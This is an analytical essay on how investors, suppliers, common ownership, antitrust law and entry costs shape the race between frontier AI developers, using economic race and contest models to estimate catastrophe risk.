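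Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's board erred by doing too much. They compare it with the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, who announced in 2021 that the company would stop selling its products through its Israeli licensee. Unilever, the parent company, responded by giving the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel. After the failed dismissal at OpenAI, some of its most safety-minded researchers left to start ventures that could compete with it. In both cases, the directors harmed investors and set back their own aims. But these are only two cases, and Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes.

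The 2023 episode also suggests that when one developer pauses alone, employees who disagree can threaten to join a rival and continue the same work. That threat would be much weaker under an agreement that covered every developer able to hire them.

Investors can also put pressure on a developer that must keep raising money. Venture capital firms usually supply money in stages, and Fried and Reiter cite work suggesting that these firms could use the next payment to push a young company to spend less effort on safety. On this view, we can learn little about investors' influence from share classes, because even founders with 50.1% of the votes have to satisfy whoever pays for the next data centre.

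A threat to withhold investment would now have little effect on Anthropic, which has more cash than it expects to need for some time. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more than they used in the first half of 2026. Investors are also in a position to make demands only if the company would have trouble replacing them. During the week of Anthropic's listing, Altman said there was "way too much investor demand and not enough supply", even as he prepared to sell shares in OpenAI. A fund that insisted on a particular policy could have lost its place to another buyer. OpenAI will be more exposed to investor pressure if the market is weaker when it lists in 2027, since it has yet to raise much of the money it has promised to spend.

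Despite its cash, Anthropic still depends on its suppliers, because it must pay much of its rent on chips and servers whatever happens to its business. Its cash would last several years if revenue stopped growing, so it could afford a short pause without asking investors for more. It would need new loans or easier terms from its suppliers for a longer one.

Some of those suppliers have more power than their shares give them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run the cloud marketplaces that brought in about 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Amazon and Google also supply its computing power. They could pressure Anthropic by favouring their own models or delaying new capacity, though they would lose sales and reduce the value of their stakes.

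SpaceX both supplies compute to Anthropic and competes with it. In mid-2026, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) reported that either company could end their compute contract with 90 days' notice, though they have since revised some of their agreements and that term may have changed. While it applied, Musk could have caused Anthropic more trouble than almost any shareholder. A developer that relies on such a supplier might hesitate to join a pacing agreement the supplier opposed.

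Lenders usually protect themselves with covenants, conditions that let them demand early repayment if a borrower takes on too much debt or sells important assets. But much of the debt for Anthropic's data centres is owed by its suppliers or by separate companies that lease chips to it. The covenants bind those borrowers, so they give lenders little direct say over which models Anthropic trains.

Investors might also influence control of Anthropic through its employees, even if investors had no vote that counted. Employees are paid partly in shares, and their special Class E shares may help decide a dispute with the trust. If investors responded to a pause by selling, the fall in price could turn employees against the trustees, though no one has observed this happening.

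### Why the warnings did not deter buyers

Investors ordered about six times as many shares as Anthropic offered in its listing, despite the company's warnings of disaster, according to The Guardian's figures in Business Standard. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that 93 of its 335 pages described risks of various kinds. SpaceX described its own risks in 38 pages. Anthropic also said that the damage from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure.

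Anthropic clearly found enough buyers at $83 despite the warnings. The six-to-one ratio probably overstates how much those buyers wanted, though, because investors who expect to receive only part of an order have reason to ask for more than they want. BlackRock got half its request, and one private investor in Texas asked for 200 shares and got four.

It is harder to tell whether the safety warnings lowered Anthropic's valuation, because other things changed at the same time. Estimates of the company's value fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October. Over those months, its quarterly growth slowed from 145% to 45%, it cut the price of its Opus models by 20%, and investors became more cautious about AI stocks in general.

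High demand does not mean that the buyers thought extinction unlikely. Suppose an investor expects, with probability p, a catastrophe that makes every asset worthless. If a share would otherwise be worth S and a bond B, their expected values are:

(1 − p)S and (1 − p)B

Dividing one by the other removes p, so the investor has the same reason to prefer the share whether p is 1% or 20%. A high p might persuade people to save less and spend more now, but it would make bonds less appealing as well as shares, because refusing to buy Anthropic's stock does not protect anyone from a catastrophe that Anthropic causes.

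Smaller accidents are different because they can ruin one company and leave its bondholders' other investments intact. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate question was whether misbehaving models would prevent Anthropic from growing. A rival's accident could hurt Anthropic too. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company warned that a serious incident at any developer might bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. Shareholders therefore have a financial reason to want their company's competitors to follow safety rules.

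The public campaign against the listing is a weaker test because it came so late. On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The physicist Max Tegmark urged investors to think about their loved ones before buying, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). News outlets were already reporting the $83 price by then, so most large investors had probably placed their orders.

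At least 80 people had signed by 18 November, and more than 1,000 eventually did, according to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. They included Oliver Hart, an economist who won a Nobel Prize for work on contracts and control rights. Tegmark was asking investors to count a danger to everyone as a personal loss. Even an investor who agreed with him could reason that someone else would buy the shares anyway. Such an appeal is more likely to work if investors act together, or if it persuades employees, customers or regulators, whom Anthropic cannot replace as easily.

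### What shareholders have asked for

Shareholders who want to change a company can put a proposal to its annual meeting. In the United States most such proposals are advisory, so the board need not act even if a majority votes in favor. Activists at Meta spent years raising children's safety through such proposals, which the company resisted. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, The Straits Times reported. The activists had identified a serious financial risk, but Zuckerberg had enough votes to ignore them.

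Proposals on AI have attracted more support at companies without a controlling founder. In February 2024, about 37% of the votes at Apple supported a request for a report on how the company used AI and what ethical guidelines it followed. That December, about 36% of the votes at Microsoft supported a request for a report on the risks of how it obtained data for AI. A board might reasonably take notice when more than a third of the votes go against it. But both proposals asked for information, and asking a company to delay a model is a much larger request. Shareholders could make a smaller one by asking a developer to publish the terms on which it would join a pacing agreement.

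Norway's sovereign wealth fund supported the Apple proposal. In 2023 the fund set out its position on AI, asking boards to take responsibility for how their companies use the technology, explain how their systems work and manage the risks. It also supported a coherent regulatory framework. The fund owns small stakes in thousands of companies, including several that compete to build frontier models, so a rule that reduced one company's sales might still benefit the fund if it made the others safer.

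## When the same investors own rival developers

Many investors besides Norway's fund hold stakes in competing developers. By June 2026 about 90 venture capital firms and other money managers had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a WIRED analysis of PitchBook data that NDTV reported. They made up 42% of OpenAI's investors and almost a third of Anthropic's. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that PitchBook's count had reached at least 95 by September. Economists call such overlapping stakes common ownership. An investor who owns part of two rivals gains nothing when one simply takes customers from the other, so shared investors might prefer a slower and less expensive race.

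These tallies give a small personal investor the same weight as Amazon, so they don't show how much of either company the shared investors own. About 30 of the firms in WIRED's count were private equity firms, hedge funds or wealth managers, which often spread their money. Many of the shared investors had also backed xAI. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all hold stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Two years earlier, the technology companies still backed different developers. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) listed Microsoft as OpenAI's backer, and Google's parent company and Amazon among Anthropic's.

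### Why investors used to choose one

Venture capital firms traditionally backed one company in a new field and avoided its direct competitors. An investor with a large stake often learns a company's plans, and founders worry that the investor will pass them to a rival or favour whichever company is doing better. The Los Angeles Times article *Venture capitalists break decades-old taboo by backing AI competitors* (2026) describes how Andreessen Horowitz invested in Abridge, which makes AI software for doctors' notes, years after backing its competitor Ambience. One of the venture firm's founders then had to meet Ambience's leaders to reassure them.

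The norm against backing rivals was already weakening before the AI boom. Under 10% of startups shared a venture investor with another startup in their industry in 1995, but over 50% did in 2018, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Common Venture Capital Investors Are Reshaping the Startup Landscape* (2024). But companies in the same industry may barely compete. Until OpenAI and Anthropic moved into each other's markets, some investors said the two barely competed, because OpenAI sold mainly to consumers and Anthropic to programmers.

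Sound Ventures, one of the first firms to back both OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Sam Altman and Dario Amodei for permission. By 2024 OpenAI was trying to stop its investors from backing its rivals as well. Reuters' *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI* (2024) reports that, while raising $6.6 billion that October, OpenAI asked investors not to fund five companies it considered close competitors: Anthropic, xAI, Safe Superintelligence and two AI search companies, Perplexity and Glean.

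A person with direct knowledge told The Information that the request was not a contract and that investors faced no penalty for ignoring it. One large investor said that OpenAI's objection alone would not stop it from backing a rival. S&P Global (2024) named nine investors in that round. Altimeter, Microsoft and Nvidia later invested in Anthropic, and Abu Dhabi's MGX was negotiating to do so in February 2026. Khosla Ventures and Thrive Capital stayed with OpenAI alone.

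### How shared ownership could change a decision

The usual theory of common ownership starts from two assumptions, which Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2020), in *Theory and Measurement of Common Ownership*, set out. Investors care about the total value of their shares, and a manager gives each investor's interests a weight that reflects the investor's influence over the company. The manager of company A then tries to maximise:

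profit of A + λ × profit of B

The number λ (lambda) is the value that A's manager places on a dollar earned by its rival, B. To calculate it, economists add up the following products over all of A's owners:

λ = Σ (control of A × cash share in B) ÷ Σ (control of A × cash share in A)

An owner's cash share is its fraction of a company's profits. The top of the formula measures how much A's influential owners gain when B earns another dollar, and the bottom measures how much they gain when A does. A ignores B's profits when λ = 0, as an ordinary competitor would, and behaves as if the two companies were one when λ = 1.

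Here is an invented example, with all the shared funds treated as a single owner:

| Owner | Votes in A | Cash share in A | Cash share in B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's founders | 50.1% | 10% | 0% |
| Shared funds | 15% | 30% | 30% |

Many small holders own the rest of A, each with too little to affect the result. If control follows votes:

λ = (0.501 × 0 + 0.15 × 0.30) ÷ (0.501 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.30) = 0.045 ÷ 0.0951 ≈ 0.47

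Now suppose A could release a model three months early and earn another $10 billion, all of it taken from B. With no shared owners, A would spend up to $10 billion to do so. With λ at 0.47, A's manager subtracts $4.7 billion for B's loss, so A would still race but would spend at most $5.3 billion.

The result changes completely if the founders' majority lets them decide everything. They then have all the control and the funds have none:

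λ = (1 × 0 + 0 × 0.30) ÷ (1 × 0.10 + 0 × 0.30) = 0

The funds still receive 30% of both companies' profits, but A's manager no longer has reason to care about B. If the founders also owned 2% of B, λ would be 0.2, because the people with control would then lose money when B did.

Azar and Vives (2025), in *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, object to the first method because it gives someone with 51% of the votes less than full control. They prefer the Banzhaf index, which counts the possible coalitions of voters in which an owner's votes would change the outcome. By that measure, the founders in the example have all the power. Backus and colleagues found that corporate governance research offers little guidance on which measure of control is right. Economists cannot work it out from market data either, because an industry may have thousands of investors and only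 a handful of companies.

Zero seems the better starting value of λ for Anthropic, because its founders have the same majority on most matters. Investors could still raise λ somewhat through informal pressure, but they could not outvote the founders on those matters.

### What happened to air fares

The best-known evidence that common ownership affects competition comes from American airlines. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2017), in *Anti-Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, chose airlines because each route is a separate market with public data on fares and passengers, and because the same large asset managers owned shares in competing airlines. They tracked fares on each route from 2001 to 2014 as the overlap among the airlines' owners changed. Average fares were 3–7% higher than they would have been under separate ownership. Passenger numbers fell as overlap rose, so growing demand probably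 didn't cause the higher fares.

The researchers also used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival asset manager, Barclays Global Investors. Airline shares were a small part of both portfolios, so expected fares are unlikely to have motivated the deal. Combining the portfolios increased common ownership more on some routes than on others, and fares rose more on the routes where it increased more. From this difference, the researchers estimated that common ownership as a whole raised fares by 10–12%, although the purchase itself added only about half a percent.

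The main dispute is over how Azar and colleagues measured common ownership. Their index combines the overlap among airlines' owners with each airline's share of the passengers on a route. An airline that cuts its fares may gain passengers, which changes the index even if ownership hasn't changed. Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, recalculated the index with real market shares and placebo ownership figures, and found that it still rose with fares. When they used real ownership and placebo market shares, the relationship disappeared. Azar and colleagues replied in *A Refutation of 'Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects'* that a placebo meant to hold market shares fixed was strongly correlated with them, so the test had not separated the effects of ownership and market share.

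The two sides also disagree about who controls a bankrupt airline. In half of the quarters studied, at least one major airline was under bankruptcy protection. Dennis and colleagues found a much weaker relationship when they assumed that shareholders lose either control or their claim on profits during bankruptcy. In *"Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership" at Seven Years*, Tecu (2021) replied that leaving out the bankruptcies makes the original result stronger. Two other teams built full models of airline competition and reached opposite conclusions.

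Azar and Vives later added the investors' holdings outside the airline industry to the analysis. Common ownership among airlines was still associated with higher fares, but common ownership across industries was associated with lower ones. Their explanation is that when one industry expands, companies in other industries benefit, so an investor who also owns those companies would want cheaper flights. Overall, ownership by the three largest index-fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, lowered fares.

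This research gives some reason to expect companies to compete less hard when their shared investors hold large stakes in that industry and little elsewhere, though the size of the effect is uncertain. It gives less reason to expect this when the shared investors are index funds. An index fund may benefit from cheap, widely available AI because it also owns shares in the companies that buy it, but it could lose a great deal if AI damaged the wider economy.

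### From higher fares to slower research

Airlines compete mainly on fares and schedules, whereas AI developers also compete on how quickly they improve their models. Korinek and Vipra found in September 2024 that the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. OpenAI had released six updates in less than 18 months, the latest within a week of Google overtaking it on a public leaderboard. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) explains how such a race can affect safety. A company can improve its expected place in the race by cutting its spending on responsible development, which encourages its rivals to cut theirs.

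Shared owners could therefore weaken price competition between developers while the developers kept training new models as fast as before. Higher prices could even speed up research by giving developers more money to spend on it.

Drug startups offer a closer comparison because they compete to finish research. Li, Liu and Taylor (2023) found that after a competitor made progress on a closely related drug, a startup was less likely to advance its own project or receive more funding if the two companies shared a venture capital investor. The effect was stronger where research was expensive and the companies' technologies were similar, both of which are true of frontier AI. In an earlier draft, Li and colleagues found the effect only in markets with few competitors and among investors with larger stakes. Taylor said in UNSW BusinessThink's *How common ownership of start-ups improves innovation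 efficiency* that shared investors may benefit society by reducing duplicated research in patent races.

But those investors held back the startup that was behind. If investors treated AI developers the same way, they would stop funding the developer in third or fourth place and let the leader continue. A government would then have fewer companies to negotiate with, and the leader might feel less pressure to hurry, but this pattern would not lead investors to slow the leader down.

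Common ownership can also speed up research. Anton, Ederer and colleagues, in *Innovation*, show that common ownership increases innovation when companies learn a lot from each other's inventions and reduces it when inventions mainly take customers from rivals. Frontier developers do plenty of both, so the paper doesn't settle which effect would be larger in AI.

### Would shared investors restrain a race?

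There is a reasonable case that they would. A fund with large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic helps pay for both sides of a contest that only one may win. It would also lose money on both stakes if an accident at one developer led to a public backlash against both. In the example above, A's manager would count 47 cents of every dollar that an accident at A cost B, and so would have more reason to prevent accidents.

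Investors have sometimes pressed rival companies to hold back. Investors with stakes in several American shale oil companies met executives and wrote letters to discourage them from expanding production, and Tecu notes that the executives seem to have listened. Azar and Vives cite other research in which common owners persuaded oil companies to adopt targets for reducing carbon emissions. The emissions case is a closer precedent for AI safety, because most of the harm from emissions falls on people outside the company. But shareholders in a typical oil company can vote against its directors, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's investors have little power to do that.

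Azar and colleagues suggest that shared owners could weaken competition without issuing instructions, just by not pushing managers to compete, since managers left alone may prefer a quiet life. Altman and Amodei don't seem to be managers of this kind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* describes executives at both companies pressing their bankers for information about the other's plans to go public. One industry executive called the rivalry "all-out war". By then about 90 investors had money in both companies. The companies might have competed even harder under separate owners, but it is difficult to see any sign that shared investors were holding them back.

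Most shared investors probably own too little of the developers to try to discourage wasteful racing. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI gives certain financial information only to those who have invested above a set amount. A small investor without that information would struggle to tell whether the company was racing wastefully. The investor would also do all the work of persuading managers while receiving a tiny part of the benefit.

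The technology companies have much larger stakes, though Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, points out that none is controlling and describes the stakes as hedges against the failure of the companies' own AI work. The companies also supply the developers, so spending that other shareholders might consider wasteful can be revenue for them. Nvidia, for example, could gain from a race even if the race reduced the combined value of its shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. The standard formula for λ omits supplier revenue because it includes only an owner's share of each developer's profits.

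Investors also have a strong reason to fund every contender. Suppose a fund has $400 million and thinks that one of four developers will become 20 times more valuable while the others fail, but doesn't know which. If it puts everything into one, it has a 25% chance of $8 billion and a 75% chance of nothing. If it puts $100 million into each, it gets $2 billion whichever developer wins. The average return is the same, but the fund doesn't have to guess the winner. When Sequoia Capital, which had backed OpenAI in 2021, joined a $6 billion funding round for xAI, Mascarenhas's *More VC Firms Are Investing in AI Rivals* compared the practice to buying an index fund.

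This way of investing probably keeps more developers competing. Under the old norm, a firm that had backed OpenAI would usually have refused to finance Anthropic or xAI. Now each developer can ask almost any large investor for money. OpenAI's request in 2024 suggests that its managers were more worried that shared investors would strengthen rivals than hopeful that they would soften competition. If money became scarce, shared investors might start choosing which of their companies to fund, as they did with drug startups, but so far they have mostly given more capital to all of them.

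### What competition law allows

An investor who wanted to slow several developers would also have to consider antitrust law. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. The Clayton Act lets authorities challenge share purchases that could substantially lessen competition and generally bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competing companies. The Justice Department has investigated airline earnings calls on which investors pushed for "capacity discipline", or restraint in adding seats.

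Lawyers disagree about whether merely owning shares in competitors should be a problem. Tecu describes one proposal to limit large investors to a single company in each industry, or to less than 1% of the industry's total value. Another would protect investors who hold less than 15%. The first would force many of OpenAI's and Anthropic's largest shared investors to sell one stake or shrink both, while the second would not affect most of them.

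A shareholder takes little legal risk by asking one developer to test its models more carefully. It would take much more by telling Anthropic that OpenAI will delay its next model if Anthropic does the same. Yet a developer that won't slow down alone needs that kind of assurance. A good motive might not protect the investor, since customers would still wait longer for better models. The 2020 research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* recommends that companies and governments oversee AI systems together to reduce pressure to race, but warns that this may be hard to do within antitrust law.

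Governments could remove much of the risk by requiring the slowdown themselves or by exempting a safety agreement from competition law. Shared investors could then support the rule openly and would have less reason to fear that one of their companies would lose customers to another.

Their support would not automatically extend to an agreement with China. The counts of shared investors cover OpenAI and Anthropic, and most other overlaps that reporters have traced are also among American companies. λ is zero for a Chinese developer in which an American company's owners hold no shares. If OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down and their customers moved to that developer, a fund that held shares in both American companies would lose on both investments. Common ownership could therefore make such a fund more willing to accept restraint between American rivals, but not restraint that exempted Chinese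 ones.

Restraint among the American companies alone could still matter a great deal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the actual race to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, is mainly between American companies. If so, shared investors who favoured a slowdown could make it easier for Washington to keep its side of an agreement, though they would have little influence over whether Beijing did the same. Even MGX, which had invested in OpenAI and xAI before its talks with Anthropic, gives Abu Dhabi an interest in several American developers but doesn't connect any of them to a Chinese one.

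## How the cost of entry changes the incentive to race

Shared investors can ease a race only between companies that are already in it, and the cost of entry affects how many companies that is. The economics of races only partly supports the idea that expensive AI means fewer racers and less danger.

### Capability, safety and enmity

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete ones. Precautions slow the team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

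Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival winning. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. A team with e = 0 therefore doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams, none of them knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and one team cuts its safety by a small amount, d. Its chance of winning rises by d ÷ μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. But if it would have won anyway, which happens one time in n, it has added d to the risk of disaster. The teams settle where the gain equals the loss:

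s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

The risk of disaster is 1 − s, or zero if the formula gives an s of 1 or more. When μ and e are both 1, the risk is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 83% for six. A team with many rivals will probably lose, so it has little reason to care how safe its own AI would be. The percentages only illustrate the mechanism, since nobody has measured μ or e.

In this model, the race is more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. If every team knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, but it has to cut safety when the runner-up is close behind. With three teams, the risk is 67% if no team knows any capability, even its own, and 75% if teams know every capability or only their own. When teams know only their own, adding teams can reduce the danger if capability matters much more than risk-taking, because only weak teams then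 take large risks and a weak team rarely beats a large field.

Owning part of a rival would lower e. A developer entitled to 20% of a rival's prize gets 0.2 instead of nothing when the rival succeeds, so e falls from 1 to 0.8. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which studies promises to share out very large AI profits, uses the same payoff, with a rival's win weighted by 1 − e. In the earlier example of common ownership, a manager who counts 47 cents of each dollar a rival earns has an e of 0.53, and the risk with two teams falls from 50% to about 6%. If founders with no stake in the rival make every decision, e stays at 1 and the risk stays at 50%.

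However, foreign shareholding could calm rival governments only so far, because money is just one source of hostility. Dividends won't do much to reassure a government that fears what a rival state would do with powerful AI.

### Adding a price of admission

Teams enter Armstrong and colleagues' race for nothing. To see what an entry cost does, economists can use a standard contest model, which Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, applies to lobbying, lawsuits and patents. Competitors spend money to win a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. If one competitor spends x and all of them together spend X, it expects:

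V × (x ÷ X) − x

Each competitor raises its spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected prize. With n equal competitors, that happens at:

x = (n − 1)V ÷ n²

Each wins one time in n, so after paying for the race it can expect to keep V ÷ n². A company will enter only if this covers the entry cost, F. If the prize is worth 900, the results are:

| Entry cost | Competitors | Race spending by each | Total race spending | Total entry costs |
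| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 6 | 125 | 750 | 150 |
| 100 | 3 | 200 | 600 | 300 |
| 225 | 2 | 225 | 450 | 450 |

When the cost of entry quadruples, the number of competitors falls from six to three and total race spending falls from 750 to 600. But each remaining company spends 200 instead of 125, because a better chance of winning gives it more reason to spend. Above an entry cost of 225, only one company would enter, so there would be no race.

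In every row, the last two columns add up to 900, the value of the prize. Companies together spend the whole prize because they keep entering until none expects a profit. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* traces this idea to a 1975 postulate by Posner, which relies on free entry. Spending equals the prize exactly here only because the numbers divide evenly. At an entry cost of 50, four companies enter, spend 875 between them and keep 25 as profit.

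In this model, a high entry cost shifts spending from racing to entry without reducing the industry's total spending. Whether that improves safety depends on what causes disasters. Three developers are safer than six if the danger comes from the industry's total effort, but they could be less safe if it comes from how hard the most aggressive developer pushes.

How much an extra dollar improves a developer's chances may matter more than the number of developers. Suppose a developer's chances depend on the square root of its spending, so that outspending a rival fourfold only doubles its odds. At an entry cost of 100, five developers now enter and spend 72 each. Their total of 360 is less than the three developers spent in the original race.

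### Sunk costs, subsidies and debts

An entry cost deters only companies that haven't paid it. If six developers have each paid 25 and the price for newcomers then rises to 100, all six will carry on, since each still expects to gain 25 by staying. They would eventually face the higher price too, because frontier costs recur with every generation of chips and models. Long compute commitments delay this, because a developer that must pay for its data centres whether it uses them or not saves little by leaving the race early.

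The prospect of large sunk costs can also make a company cautious. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) starts from the usual theory of irreversible investment, in which a company waits longer to invest when a mistake would cost more. Fear of finishing second makes the company invest sooner.

A government can undo the effect of a high entry cost fairly cheaply. Suppose three developers have each paid 100 to enter. A fourth would expect to keep only 56, so it stays out unless a government covers the other 44. With that subsidy, the fourth enters, total race spending rises from 600 to 675, and each of the first three has paid 100 for a position now worth 56.

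Competitors are rarely equal, either. Corchón shows that the weakest may drop out even when entry is free. If two developers pay 1 for a unit of race effort and a third pays 2 or more, the third does best by spending nothing, and the other two spend 225 each. A subsidy that lowers the third developer's cost below 2 brings it back. So does a government that values winning much more than a company would, because the decision to compete depends on the cost relative to the value of the prize.

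Debt can push a developer towards recklessness. A hypothetical developer owes 100. If it moves slowly, it will earn 100, all of which goes to lenders. If it rushes, it has a 30% chance of earning 250 and otherwise earns nothing. Rushing lowers expected earnings to 75 but raises shareholders' expected return from zero to 45. Lenders would want to prevent this, and could if their covenants allowed it.

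The model also assumes a fixed prize and a finish line. A Lawfare article argues that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge leaks so quickly that racing ahead often speeds up rivals. If so, V is smaller than racers believe. But if race spending also makes AI more useful, the prize grows with it. Corchón finds that each competitor then spends more, and some of that spending is no longer wasted.

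### Does a shared danger restrain anyone?

Tan argues that adding a disaster to the contest model would not stop the race, however large the disaster. Suppose a rival will release its AI whatever you do, with probability p of a catastrophe in which you lose D. Your expected loss from the catastrophe is p × D whether you race or wait, so only the advantage of being first affects your choice. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which companies deploy AI despite expecting to lose by it.

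Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar result in a model where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they all race, even though reaching artificial general intelligence has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a company will suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it joins the race, so it may as well try to win.

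Tan's result depends on the rival going ahead regardless. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. A disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. When the hazard is low, the firms always race. When it is intermediate, either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium but racing at full speed no longer is.

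A simpler game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has the same three zones. Two developers each commit to safe or unsafe work, and an unsafe developer may lose everything. Both choose unsafe work if the maximum chance of that loss is below about 52%, and both choose safe work if it is above 92%. Between those values, either outcome can last. In this game the loss falls only on the developer that took the risk, so restraint is easier to explain than in a race where cautious developers are also harmed.

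The effect of information about rivals also depends on whether they can respond to each other. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their level of safety once, so learning that a rival is close only leads them to choose a lower level. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can slow down, watch each other, and speed up again if the other cheats. When capabilities stay hidden for a while, a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival reacts, which makes a mutual slowdown harder to sustain. An agreement between states would probably be more like Fudenberg and Koh's model, because the states would keep checking on each other.

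### Fewer rivals, or a smaller prize for winning

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much the number of developers could matter. In the paper, during the period from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists, each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. An extra rival gives a lab one more competitor to take the prize from and makes the lab's own research a smaller part of the total danger.

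| Arrangement | Share of compute on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| A common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the race to them, so the table shows how danger might change rather than how large it is. Gan also assumes that labs keep the same compute when a rival leaves, whereas in the contest model the remaining labs spend more. That extra spending could cancel some of the benefit of having fewer labs.

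*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of Bueno de Mesquita's co-authors, reaches the opposite conclusion. It assumes that the most reckless developer alone determines the risk to everyone. The reward for a little extra recklessness then depends on (n − 1) ÷ n², the same term as in the contest model, which is largest with two developers (n = 2). Suppose the benefit of winning is a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe, and a small advantage is very likely to decide the winner. By Polborn's formula, the chance of catastrophe is then about 29% with six developers, 39% with three and 42% with two.

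Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes towards speed and the risk rises. Giving each firm more resources lowers the risk when there are few firms but raises it when there are many. High entry costs would tend to leave fewer and richer developers, which would lower the risk if the number of firms is below the point where extra resources start to raise it. That point is unknown for real AI developers.

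Rising costs could make a race more dangerous for a time if they leave a developer behind without forcing it out. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state far behind has little hope of winning, so it waits. A state only somewhat behind a bitter rival cuts corners, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Cheaper imitation could prolong the danger by keeping a developer somewhat behind when it would otherwise have dropped out.

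Armstrong and colleagues' finding about enmity is their most dependable, because more enmity never reduces the danger in Stafford and colleagues' model either. Making victory matter less also helps in the other models. Gan finds that three separate labs would face a 12% chance of catastrophe, instead of 75%, if speed earned no advantage in the contest. That comparison probably overstates the benefit, because the contest explains between 39% and 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule, depending on which cause Gan removes first. Tan also proposes sharing the prize, along with making developers liable for the harm they cause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), which argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, gives the loser of a safe race a payoff of 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and is equivalent to Armstrong and colleagues' enmity.

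A high entry cost does not by itself reduce the winner's advantage. Its effect on safety through the number of racers is uncertain, and the argument that it improves safety depends partly on whether a few developers can agree to stop racing.

### Few developers, many vetoes

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups cooperate more easily because each member gets a larger share of what its own effort achieves. Suppose one developer's restraint costs it 10 and prevents expected losses of 45, which all the developers would have shared equally. With three developers, its share of the prevented losses is 15, so it gains from restraint even if nobody else joins in. With six, its share is only 7.50, so it would rather leave restraint to the others.

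The example leaves out customers who switch to faster rivals, and it counts only the developers' losses. Most victims of a disaster would be other people, so even three developers that cooperated perfectly might accept too much risk. Still, a small group is easier to convene and monitor. Only six companies signed the September accord with the Trump administration on safety audits, and one of them was Nvidia, a supplier. Gan points out that the accord doesn't limit speed.

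The same advantage can help developers resist regulation. Corchón's survey finds that Olson was too pessimistic about large groups in cases where every member enjoys the whole benefit, as with a law that protects everyone. If effort gets harder the more each person gives, the larger group puts in more total effort. When members must divide the benefit, a smaller group can put in more effort than a larger one because each member gets a bigger share. A few developers defending their profits against a limit on training would be in roughly the position of that smaller group.

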